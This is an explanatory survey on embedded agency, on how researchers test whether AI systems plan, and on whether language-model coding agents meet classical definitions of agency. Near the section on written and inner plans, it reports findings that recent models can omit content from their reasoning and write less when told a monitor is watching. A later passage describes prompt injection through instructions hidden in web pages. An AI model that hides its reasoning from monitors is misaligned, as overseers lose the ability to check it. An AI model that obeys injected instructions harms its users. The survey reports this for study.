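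Because Emmy is smaller than her world, she can't store even one complete and accurate description of it. Bayesian learning has its strongest guarantees when the agent gives the true description some probability at the start. Otherwise, the agent's predictions will still be nearly as good as those of the best hypothesis it considers, but its probabilities may be badly wrong or keep changing forever.

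Suppose someone has taken the parcel home, which the robot's model doesn't allow for, and the scanner now names rooms at random. Eventually it will have named one room two more times than the other. The robot will then be 94% sure that the parcel is in that room and will go in, losing 24 points on average, 20 for entering the wrong room and 4 for the readings. Its designer could add "somewhere else" as a third possibility, but can't add everything that might happen. The robot's probabilities still serve as its beliefs, but the truth may not be among the possibilities it considers.

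Emmy's other problem is that she has to reason about actions she won't take. To compare entering room A with entering room B, an agent has to know what would happen in each case. If it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will enter A, it assigns probability 0 to entering B. Calculating its expected utility given that it enters B then means dividing 0 by 0.

Demski and Garrabrant show that logical proof can lead to something worse. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider this sentence:

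*If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing.*

If there is a proof of this sentence, the agent will find it and take the $5. The sentence will then be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10. So the agent's logic can prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, any sentence for which the logic can prove this is itself provable. The agent therefore finds the proof, given enough time, and takes the $5, so thinking for longer doesn't help.

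Demski and Garrabrant don't expect future machines to turn down $10 bills for this reason. They argue that nobody has a good general account of how an agent inside its world should work out what would happen if it acted differently. The parcel robot doesn't have this problem because its designer supplied a rule that gives the result of every action, whether or not the robot will take it.

An agent could instead occasionally try each action at random to learn what happens. But an action may have different results when it is part of the agent's normal behaviour than when it is a random trial. In one example, an interviewer who can read people's characters could still hire a security guard who might steal once, unpredictably, but wouldn't hire one who steals as a matter of policy.

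*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their environment. Ordinary AIXI considers only computable environments, and since AIXI itself is uncomputable, none of those environments can contain it. The extended agents can consider environments that contain agents like themselves, using a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle.

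Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. An agent that considers only what its choice causes will betray its copy, while an agent that treats its choice as evidence of what the copy will choose will expect the copy to do the same as it does, and will cooperate. Both agents maximise expected utility, so that rule doesn't fully define a rational decision until we specify what "the expected result of this action" means.

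An agent that treats its choices as evidence must also remain slightly unsure what it will do, or it will again divide 0 by 0. The extended agents can reason about being part of the world, but they are too large to fit inside it because they still begin with a probability for every computable universe.

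## What is planning, and how can one tell that a system plans?

The parcel robot can reach its best possible score, 5.29, in two ways. It can *plan*, which means working out the consequences of several possible courses of action before it acts, and then choose the best one. Or it can follow a stored rule, which is to keep taking readings until one room leads by two and then enter that room. Such a rule is a *habit* because it links a situation directly to an action. The robot's designer may have used planning to find the rule, but the robot doesn't plan when it follows it.

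Someone watching the two robots fetch parcels couldn't tell them apart. But if the penalty for entering the wrong room rises to 200, the robot that follows the stored rule loses points, while a planner given the new penalty recalculates, waits for a lead of four, and still averages 2.57 points per parcel.

### Three steps to a parcel

In *classical planning*, the oldest form of planning in AI, a program searches for a sequence of actions that turns a known starting state into one that meets a goal. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced the usual notation in 1971 with STRIPS, a program for a robot called Shakey. A state is a list of facts. An action has *preconditions*, which must be on the list before the robot can take that action, and *effects*, which are the facts it adds and removes.

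Suppose the robot knows that the parcel is in room A, whose door is closed. Room B is empty and its door is open.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open door A | robot in corridor, door A closed | door A open | door A closed |
| Enter room A | robot in corridor, door A open | robot in A | robot in corridor |
| Enter room B | robot in corridor, door B open | robot in B | robot in corridor |
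| Pick up parcel | robot in A, parcel in A | robot has parcel | parcel in A |

The goal is "robot has parcel". At the start, the robot can open door A or enter room B. The planner tries both on a copy of the list. If the robot enters room B, no action has its preconditions met, so the planner drops that branch. If the robot opens door A, it can then enter room A and pick up the parcel. The planner finds this three-step plan without moving the robot.

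The planner could also have worked backwards from the goal. Only picking up the parcel achieves it, which requires being in room A, and getting there requires an open door.

Planning is difficult because there are so many possible sequences of actions. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of twenty steps. Planners therefore need a quick estimate of how far each state is from the goal. One common method is to solve a much easier version of the problem, in which actions never make a true fact false, and use the length of that solution as the estimate.

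### Tree search with a learned model

Classical planning needs someone to write the table of actions. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and video games, learns its own model from experience and searches through it. DeepMind trained the model to predict only the reward, how good a position is, and which moves look promising. The search uses nothing else, so the model doesn't have to reproduce the board.

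Before each move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures. It follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that it hasn't considered yet, estimates how good that position is, and passes the estimate back up to every move that led there. Then it starts again from the top. In a simplified form, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

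*Q*(*a*) is the average estimate for move *a* so far, *P*(*a*) is how promising the network rated the move before any search, *N*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the total number of tries for all the moves. The constant *c* controls how much the search explores.

Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has tried move X eight times and move Y once. X has an average of 0.5 and an initial rating of 0.7, so it scores 0.5 + 0.7 × 3/9 = 0.73. Y has an average of 0.4 and an initial rating of 0.3, so it scores 0.4 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.85. The search tries Y next, although X seems better so far, because it has tried Y only once. When the search ends, MuZero usually plays the move it tried most often.

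We know that STRIPS and MuZero plan because programmers wrote their search procedures. Researchers need other evidence to tell whether an animal or a trained network plans.

### Changing the value or the layout

Psychologists developed the standard test for planning in rats. In an experiment that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The researchers then made some of the rats ill after they ate pellets away from the lever, so that these rats no longer wanted them. When these rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less than the others did. They couldn't have learned this from pressing it, because it no longer delivered pellets. They seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets. Adams later found that rats with much more practice kept pressing, as one would expect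 of a habit.

The same test works on an artificial system. The experimenter changes the value of an outcome or the layout of the environment, makes sure the system has information about the change, and observes what it does before any retraining.

Testing a system by changing the values can give different results from testing it by changing the layout. For example, a robot at a junction can take the left corridor to the west lift, which goes to the mail room, or the right corridor to the east lift, which goes to the store. Deliveries to the mail room are worth 10 points and deliveries to the store 4, so the robot should go left. It might have learned this in any of the ways in the table. One test raises the value of deliveries to the store to 20 points. The other keeps the values the same but swaps the destinations of the two lifts. In both tests, the right corridor becomes the better choice.

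| What the robot stores | After the change of value | After the change of layout |
|---|---|---|
| "At the junction, go left" | left | left |
| "Left ends at the mail room, right ends at the store" | right | left |
| Each corridor and each lift separately | right | right |

The robot in the middle row stores where each choice ends up but not the steps in between. It can compare outcomes, so it adapts when their values change, but it can't work out how swapping the lifts changes its routes. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Ida Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) found that people also adjust better to changed values than to changed layouts, so they may rely partly on stored forecasts of where their choices end up.

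As with the rewired motors, a robot with a large enough lookup table could pass both tests. An experimenter can make this unlikely by using changes that the designer could not have anticipated and the training could not have covered, but ruling it out requires examining the robot's internal workings.

### Reading and rewriting a plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied a network that had learned the game on an 8×8 grid with four boxes. The network had no built-in world model or search procedure, but it solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving.

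Earlier definitions of planning in reinforcement learning required an explicit world model. Bush and colleagues require only that an agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. The agent can make these predictions by any method.

They first trained linear probes, like those used on the Othello network, to predict two things about each square from the network's activity: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions for all the squares mostly formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets.

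These paths developed over the first moments of a puzzle, several at a time, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one or matched a box to a different target. When the researchers kept the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the arrows predicted the player's later moves more accurately.

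But a system can predict its own movements without planning them. A commuter who always drives home the same way can predict where she will be in ten minutes without having compared any routes. Bush and colleagues therefore tried to write a different plan into the network. They made 200 puzzles with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route.

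The player then solved the puzzle by the long route between 90% and 99% of the time, depending on which of the network's three layers the researchers edited. With patterns from untrained probes, it did so about 30% of the time. In 200 other puzzles, the researchers tried to redirect a box in the same way and succeeded between 56% and 81% of the time. Results with patterns from untrained probes varied widely, so some of these comparisons are imprecise, but in the last layer, the success rate for boxes was 81% with patterns from trained probes and 4% with those from untrained probes.

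This is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which the network seems to detect a problem and change its plan. In some of these examples, walls appear or disappear during a puzzle, much as in the layout test. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment. Their main network was unusually easy to interpret because each position in its layers corresponds to a square on the board.

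### A chess move and a rhyme

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network that suggests moves for the chess program Leela. Leela also searches through future positions, but they used the network alone. They chose puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one didn't, since these were more likely to require looking ahead.

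In positions with a single best line of play, a probe could identify the best move two turns ahead, after the opponent's reply, 92% of the time. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers replaced its activity at one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. Replacing the activity at the square where the later move would land often made the network much less likely to find the right current move. The same replacement at most other squares had little effect.

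So intervening did change the network's choice, but the researchers disrupted a plan rather than writing in a new one. Looking ahead along one line is also a weaker form of planning than comparing several. Bush and colleagues note that the study didn't investigate a wider capacity to plan. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Diogo Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the Leela network considers more than one line and uses information from up to seven moves ahead.

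Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a simpler kind of plan in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They gave it the opening line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it finished with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". The researchers found patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of the opening line, before the model had written any of the next one. This suggests that the model, though it writes one token at a time, did not simply improvise until it needed a rhyme.

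When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", even though this didn't rhyme. Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70% of the time. The chosen word therefore shapes the words that come before it. The model also had two candidate words available, but the experiment doesn't show that it compared the lines they would lead to.

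### Planning puzzles

Tests of whether language models could solve planning problems used to give much less favourable results. PlanBench, a set of tests by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, includes classical problems about stacking blocks. A disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names of the actions and facts with unrelated words. This doesn't affect a classical planner, which uses only the actions' preconditions and effects. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the ordinary problems and almost none of the disguised ones, which suggested that it was relying on familiar text about blocks.

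That finding is now out of date. In September 2024, Valmeekam and two colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones.

Recent models do well even when nobody gives them the rules. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to find out what each action does before it can plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold, which lets a model keep notes as it plays. With another scaffold, it scored 99% and did better than people on 96% of the levels, according to an ARC Prize post quoted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). Because the scores depend on the scaffold, they measure the whole language-model agent and not just the model.

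Astra's notes look much like the input to a classical planner. In one game, Astra recorded the current state of the mechanisms and listed which control performed each operation. Marcus, who has long criticized AI systems for lacking symbolic models, was impressed, but pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust this ability was or how the system worked.

### Tasks that take a person a week

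Another measure of what agents can do is the length of the tasks they complete. The evaluation organisation METR defines an agent's *50% time horizon* as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then fit a curve to the agent's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time *t*, the curve has the form

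P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

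The trend is more certain than the horizons, partly because most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

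A long horizon is good evidence of competence, but an agent could achieve one by knowing a standard solution, or by trying something, reading the error message and trying again. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. A person might need days for this, but nobody could plan all of it in advance, and an agent that responds well to errors might make a lot of progress. METR also notes that agents are usually several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go. The horizon measures how long the task takes a person, so it doesn't show how far ahead the agent planned.

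Habits alone are probably not enough for every week-long task, since no stored list of responses could cover all the situations that might come up. The change-of-value test would provide more direct evidence of planning. Halfway through a task, an experimenter could tell the agent that the customer now cares about speed instead of cost, or that software it was going to use is no longer available. A planner should change every upcoming step that this news affects, including steps that come long before it would have run into the problem.

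Agents also do worse when success is hard to check. METR asked models to design evaluations that it could use in its own research, and its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough, though Faisal reports that the newest models came closer than models from a year earlier. Choosing a research direction requires predicting the results of several options without trying them all, so these tasks may depend more on planning than debugging does. But they also require knowledge and taste, so failing at them doesn't show that a model can't plan.

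### Written plans and inner plans

Language-model agents often write out a plan before acting, and people usually read that plan to find out what an agent intends. Levine notes, for instance, that the investigators of the Hugging Face hack relied on transcripts of the agents' reasoning. But the text may not describe the process that produces the action. The rhyming model, for example, had settled on "rabbit" without writing anything about it.

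Lindsey and colleagues also found that the same model's account of how it did a sum didn't match what it had done. When they asked it to add 36 and 59, one group of internal pathways estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

AI models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report on the findings,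 *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier research had found slower progress. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated GPT-5.5's limit at about three minutes on a different set of problems and found that the limit for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

Solving a mathematics problem differs from planning, but both can require many intermediate steps. A model that can take those steps internally has less need to write its plans down, and it may leave things out of what it does write. The institute found that recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. The institute has no figures for how often models leave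 things out in ordinary use.

Written reasoning still matters when a task is too long for the model to work out internally. The text is then part of the agent's working memory, and later steps depend on it. One can test this dependence much as Bush and colleagues tested the Sokoban network, by changing the plan and seeing whether the action changes. Suppose a language model controls the parcel robot and writes that it will take the left of two equally short corridors. If someone changes "left" to "right" and the robot still goes left, the written plan probably didn't guide it. The corridors must be equally short, or the model might notice that the edited plan was worse and correct it.

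## Do today's language-model agents meet the classical definitions?

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to make its online shop accept payment in euros. The agent reads the existing code, writes a list of steps in a notes file, edits the program and runs its tests. Some tests fail, so it revises its work and runs them again. After four hours and several hundred calls to a language model, it reports that the shop accepts euros.

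Willison (2026) describes a coding agent as software that acts as a harness, or scaffold, for a language model. As in other language-model agents, the model only writes requests, and the scaffold carries them out.

### One coding agent and five definitions

The table gives verdicts for the whole coding agent and for the bare model, meaning the trained network answering one prompt with one reply. All five definitions are older than language models, so the verdicts are inferences from the definitions' wording.

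| Definition | Coding agent | Bare model |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes. It perceives files and test results, and acts by editing files and running commands. | Yes, but only as a calculator does. One can view the prompt as its observation and the reply as its action. |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes, while it has a task. Its edits change the test results it sees later, and a goal that someone gave it counts as its agenda. | No. It stops after replying, and the reply doesn't affect what it receives next. |
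| Weak notion | Mostly. It works unattended, responds to failed tests and adds steps on its own initiative, but its social ability is limited. | No. It runs only when called and can't check whether anything has changed. |
| Strong notion | Yes, if it is enough that people naturally describe it in mental terms. Unclear, if it must represent its beliefs and desires explicitly. | No. It lacks the four weak properties, which the strong notion also requires. |
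| Belief-desire-intention | Partly. Its notes can serve as beliefs and intentions, but nothing makes it keep to them. | No. It can't carry an intention over to another call. |

Under the weak notion, the coding agent is reactive only when it checks its environment. If a colleague edits the same file while the model is writing, the agent won't notice until it reads the file again. Its social ability is more doubtful, because Wooldridge used the term to mean negotiating and cooperating with others who have their own goals. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) reports the criticism that developers often train language models to answer users' requests, not to interact with other agents. Models trained this way may do badly at tasks that depend on what other agents believe and want.

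An item on the coding agent's list of steps can play all three roles Bratman gave to intentions. The agent plans how to do it, avoids changes that would conflict with it, and tries again if a test fails. But the model processes the list from scratch at every call and may abandon an item for no good reason, or the scaffold may drop the list from the context window. A BDI interpreter, by contrast, keeps an intention until one of its rules removes it.

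The bare model fails Franklin and Graesser's definition less clearly than the table suggests. Within a single reply, each token the model generates becomes part of its input for the next, so its outputs do affect its later inputs. But this would make it an agent only if its own unfinished reply counted as its environment. That seems too broad a use of "environment", as it did for the payroll program that read its own earlier output.

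### Old agents under a new name

Some agent researchers think that language models have changed how people build agents but not what an agent is. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that "agentic AI" is largely a fashionable name for what the field already called intelligent agents. One example is a home energy system that IBM calls agentic, in which separate agents control the thermostat, lights and appliances. Botti points out that this is an ordinary multi-agent system, which researchers have studied for decades. Botti accepts that language models bring a real advance, because they can break an arbitrary instruction into steps, while a traditional BDI agent has only a fixed library of plans.

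Like Botti, Dignum and Dignum want developers to use the older research, but they are more doubtful that today's systems are truly agents. They find no explicit beliefs, desires or intentions in these systems and no mechanism for commitment, so people can infer a system's intentions only from its behavior. In one of their examples, an agent books flights for a conference that arrive just in time for the first session and leave just after the last. The next time, it books a return flight for the morning of the last day because that flight is on sale.

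An agent with the explicit goal of attending the whole conference could have rejected the cheap flight. But the example shows only that the agent holds its goal unreliably, not that it has no goal. A human assistant might make the same mistake. Explicit attitudes don't always prevent such mistakes, since the AgentSpeak robot believed the parcel was in room B and still walked on to room A. Botti and the Dignums disagree partly because Botti judges the systems by what they do, while the Dignums judge them by how they are organised.

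Dignum and Dignum also argue that true agency emerges only in relation to others. Suppose someone wants to avoid a visitor and has a personal agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should answer only if it already has that information. If the agents communicate in ordinary language, it might instead ask the visitor and explain who wanted to know. Older agent languages prevent this confusion by having separate message types for asking what an agent already knows and asking it to find something out. The example supports using formal messages, but it is a weak reason to deny that a system working alone is an agent. Requiring relations with others would also exclude the parcel robot.

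Bădică and colleagues agree with Botti about the terminology but describe an important difference in how the systems take in facts. Someone can add a fact to a traditional knowledge base, and the system will use it from then on. If someone tells a language model that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use this in the current conversation but not in the next user's. A coding agent's notes file partly makes up for this, which is another reason the whole system does better in the table than the model alone.

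Developers can also combine the approaches. Bădică and colleagues describe NatBDI, which stores its beliefs and plans as sentences. A language-processing model checks whether the beliefs imply the conditions for using a plan. If no plan fits, a policy learned by reinforcement learning chooses the action. Such a system meets the BDI definition by construction, even under the Dignums' requirement that attitudes be explicit.

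### Generating a course of action

Other researchers have written new definitions. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, defines an agent by four parts:

- a goal *G*, which may be incomplete or change over time;
- a policy generator Π, which works out what to do from the goal, the observations, the memory and the available tools;
- a memory *M*, which persists from one interaction to the next;
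- an environment interface *E*, which consists of the actions the agent can take and the observations it can receive.

The coding agent has all four. A stateless language model isn't an agent because it has no memory and doesn't pursue goals across interactions.

Requiring a policy generator excludes much more. Kubernetes, a system for running software on many computers, uses small programs called operators to keep that software in a desired state. An operator compares the actual state with the desired one and applies corrections that a developer chose in advance, much like a thermostat. It can run unattended for years, but Foster doesn't count it as an agent because it only executes a policy, while an agent, in Foster's view, pursues a goal.

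Foster treats agency as a matter of degree, ranging from fixed procedures, through adjustable policies and planners, to open-ended policy generators. A classical planner ranks just below the open-ended generators because engineers give it a complete list of actions and their effects. The coding agent has to find out while it works what a tool does or whether an action is reversible. By this standard, a language-model system is closer to being an agent than a BDI program with a library of ready-made plans is, which nearly reverses the Dignums' verdict.

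One could object that a trained network is also a fixed function once training ends, so it too only executes a policy. Foster acknowledges this and answers that the designers didn't have to list the relevant behaviours or supply a model of the task. The distinction therefore depends partly on what the designers did, as Russell and Norvig's idea of autonomy did in the example of the self-resetting clock. The coding agent passes because nobody worked out the steps for accepting euros before it started.

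Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, also sets minimum requirements. An agent must measurably and persistently change its environment, pursue goals through several steps of planning and execution, and keep a representation of the environment's state between interactions. These requirements exclude the bare model, and they exclude a basic chatbot because it only turns inputs into outputs. Bent wants researchers to agree on such a minimum because benchmarks for "AI agents" currently test different things. One paper used "agent" for a group of language models making medical decisions, while another at the same conference used it for systems learning to play hide-and-seek.

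### Agency from outside and from within

Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, accept that coding agents can be competent but deny that they have genuine agency. They call a system *agentic* if its competence comes from workflows that engineers built around it, and *agentive* if its abilities arise within it. They compare systems by their goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning.

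On most of these dimensions, the coding agent relies heavily on outside sources. Its user supplies the goal, and its developers write a description of who it is. The model makes most of the decisions, but the scaffold helps regulate them. The agent records what it learns about the shop's code in a file, and its weights stay the same. Downes (2026) quotes the paper's description of a fuller kind of learning, in which an agent keeps updating its own parameters from both actual use and experiences it simulates with its world model.

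A better scaffold can improve an agent's performance. The software company LangChain tested the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex, with two scaffolds on 89 command-line tasks. The model scored 52.8 out of 100 with a standard scaffold and 66.5 with an improved one, according to *coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin. The improved scaffold prompted the model to check and fix its work, gave it a map of its surroundings at the start, and detected when it was repeating the same command. Engineers added all these forms of self-regulation without changing the model.

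The result supports Xing and colleagues' description of today's systems, but it doesn't settle whether agency has to come from within. People don't usually conclude that pilots lack agency because they use checklists someone else wrote. If the agent includes the scaffold, it also includes the loop detector, so Xing and colleagues need a reason to draw the boundary around the model alone.

The best reason to distinguish a model's own abilities from those supplied by its scaffold is probably that the model keeps its own abilities when the scaffold changes. A model that can detect its own repetition will do so in any scaffold, but one that relies on an external detector will get stuck if someone removes it. The distinction therefore helps predict how a system will behave in a different scaffold, even for readers who don't accept it as a definition of agency.

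Even those who do accept it might not want to build agentive systems. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes how developers can build either integrated agents that take over more of their own control or bounded services that forecast, plan and check while people remain in charge. According to the paper, robust autonomy may require tight integration. Xing and colleagues think agentive systems could have more autonomy and still remain under human oversight.

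### Borrowed goals

If the coding agent wants the shop to accept euros at all, it is only because the company asked it to. Some people conclude that it is a tool and not an agent. They argue that an agent must have goals of its own, and that this system's goals all come from its users and developers.

Employees are agents even when someone else sets their goals. A programmer at the same company might add the euro payments because she was told to, too, and nobody would deny that she was an agent while she did it. Software agents have also had goals set by others from the start. Western University's *We the Doomers* describes agents at IBM whose goals included working out which warehouse aisle should supply a bulk order. Bent explicitly allows an agent's goals to come from outside, as Franklin and Graesser did.

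A defender of the argument can reply that the programmer adopted her manager's goal for reasons of her own. She wants her salary, she may like the work, and she could refuse or resign. The coding agent may refuse some requests, but its developers trained it to do so. This reply has to depend on what the programmer can do with her goals, such as weighing one against another, and not only on where they came from, because she also got many of them from evolution and her upbringing.

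An agent can invent its own goals and still be unable to decide between them and goals suggested by others. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) discusses systems that choose their own goals as they explore. One of them, GANGSTR, has a tutor that sometimes suggests a goal, which GANGSTR immediately pursues. The paper recommends giving such agents a way to decide between their own goals and the tutor's, so that, like children, some would be more teachable than others.

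Some philosophers require an agent's actions to be *authentic*. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes agents, whose actions are authentically theirs, from systems that are merely self-driven, meaning they run without help. The coding agent is clearly self-driven while it works. It would come closer to authenticity if it had stable goals against which it weighed the company's request. Russell and Norvig's definition and the weak notion don't require such goals, so taking its goals from the company doesn't disqualify the coding agent under either.

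Even when a developer supplies the goal, the instructions leave many decisions to the agent. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *(No) Separation of Concerns* that a coding agent that adds a feature also decides how long the feature keeps users' data, whether personal data goes into the logs, and whether a new screen works with a screen reader. The developer may then approve the result without anyone having made these choices deliberately.

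A more important difference between the coding agent and the programmer is how they recognise whose goals to adopt. If the programmer finds a comment on a website telling her to delete the customer database, she won't treat it as an order. Foster notes that a language-model agent interprets a web page with the same machinery it uses for its user's instructions, so nothing in its structure separates an observation from a command. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in the page, and the agent may then pursue the attacker's goal as competently as it would the user's. Foster suggests keeping a record of *authority*, which covers what an agent is allowed to do for a given person rather than what it is able to do.

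### The network, the whole system or the character

So far, "the coding agent" has meant the model with its scaffold. The term could also refer to the network alone, or to the character that the network plays.

The network is a poor candidate under most of the definitions. It has no memory of earlier calls, and it can serve many users at once. It might be adding euro payments for one company while removing them for another, and the network as a whole isn't pursuing either goal.

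*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, 2023) argues for thinking about language models in terms of characters. A model that has learned from text by many kinds of people can continue a conversation as any of them, and developers steer it towards playing a helpful assistant. The paper uses a guessing game to show why we shouldn't treat that character as a person. The user asks yes-or-no questions about an object the model has supposedly thought of. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits. A person who had really thought of an object would name the same one both times.

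A scaffold can change this by giving the model a notes file. If the model writes down its object at the start and consults the file at the end, it should name the same object every time. The coding agent's list of steps likewise settles choices that the model alone would have left open.

Developers usually define a coding agent's character at the top of its instructions. nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* (2026) compares several of these openings. OpenAI's instructions describe GPT-5.2 as "a terminal-based coding assistant" and GPT-5.3-Codex as a coding agent that shares a workspace with the user and collaborates on the user's goals. nilenso thinks this description matters because the model receives it with every request, but the comparison doesn't measure how much the wording changes the model's behavior.

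The character helps us predict behaviour. If the instructions describe a cautious engineer, we can expect the system to run the tests before it finishes. But a character can't edit files, and it has a past only if something stores one. If a model with real tools plays a careless engineer, it may really delete the database. The model with its scaffold fits the classical definitions best, because it includes everything that observes, remembers and acts. Preferences are harder to assign, since the same network gave very different rankings when researchers told it to answer as different politicians.

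### Is it still the same agent?

Suppose the company replaces the model halfway through the task and keeps the notes. The new model reads the list of steps and continues. It has the same goal and memory, but a different network chose the steps.

Perrier and Bennett argue in *Position* (2025) that language-model agents differ from ordinary agents in ways that make it unclear what they are, and that researchers need criteria for identifying them. In *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), they propose five measures and test them in five experiments with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They score each measure on a scale from 0 to 1, and every score they list is exactly 0 or 1.

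| Measure | What it tests | Experiments with a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | If someone creates the agent repeatedly from the same prompt, does it give the expected name and role? | 0 of 5 |
| Continuity | Can it recall facts from earlier in the session, such as an ID number? | 3 of 5 |
| Consistency | Does it answer the same way when someone rewords the question? | 4 of 5 |
| Persistence | Does it describe itself and its goals similarly in different sessions? | 3 of 5 |
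| Recovery | Does it return to its original description after a distraction and three corrections? | 1 of 5 |

The recovery score after *k* corrections is

*R*ₖ = 1 − *d*(corrected, original) / *d*(distracted, original),

with negative values counted as 0. Here *d* is the distance between two of the agent's descriptions of itself, which one can calculate from their embeddings. If a distraction moves the description 0.4 away from the original and the corrections bring it back to 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75.

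In one experiment, some parts of the agent's identity changed faster than others. Its role and version number had drifted considerably by the sixth turn, while its main directive and catchphrase stayed fairly stable. Its overall description then moved sharply away from the original around the eleventh turn.

These results are preliminary. Perrier and Bennett say that the zeros for identifiability don't mean the agent had no identity, because the measure requires a close match. The persistence score divides the change between neighbouring sessions by the largest change between any two sessions. With only two sessions these are the same number, so any noticeable change, however small, gives a score near 0. With more sessions, an agent that changes slightly can get the same score as one that changes completely. A current model might also do much better than GPT-4o mini.

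Perrier and Bennett also gave the agents planning tasks, and agents with stable identities didn't reliably plan well. In one experiment, the agent got a perfect persistence score both with and without a memory that retrieved earlier text, but it planned better without the memory. An agent that can't state its assigned name may still follow a plan well if it has the right tools.

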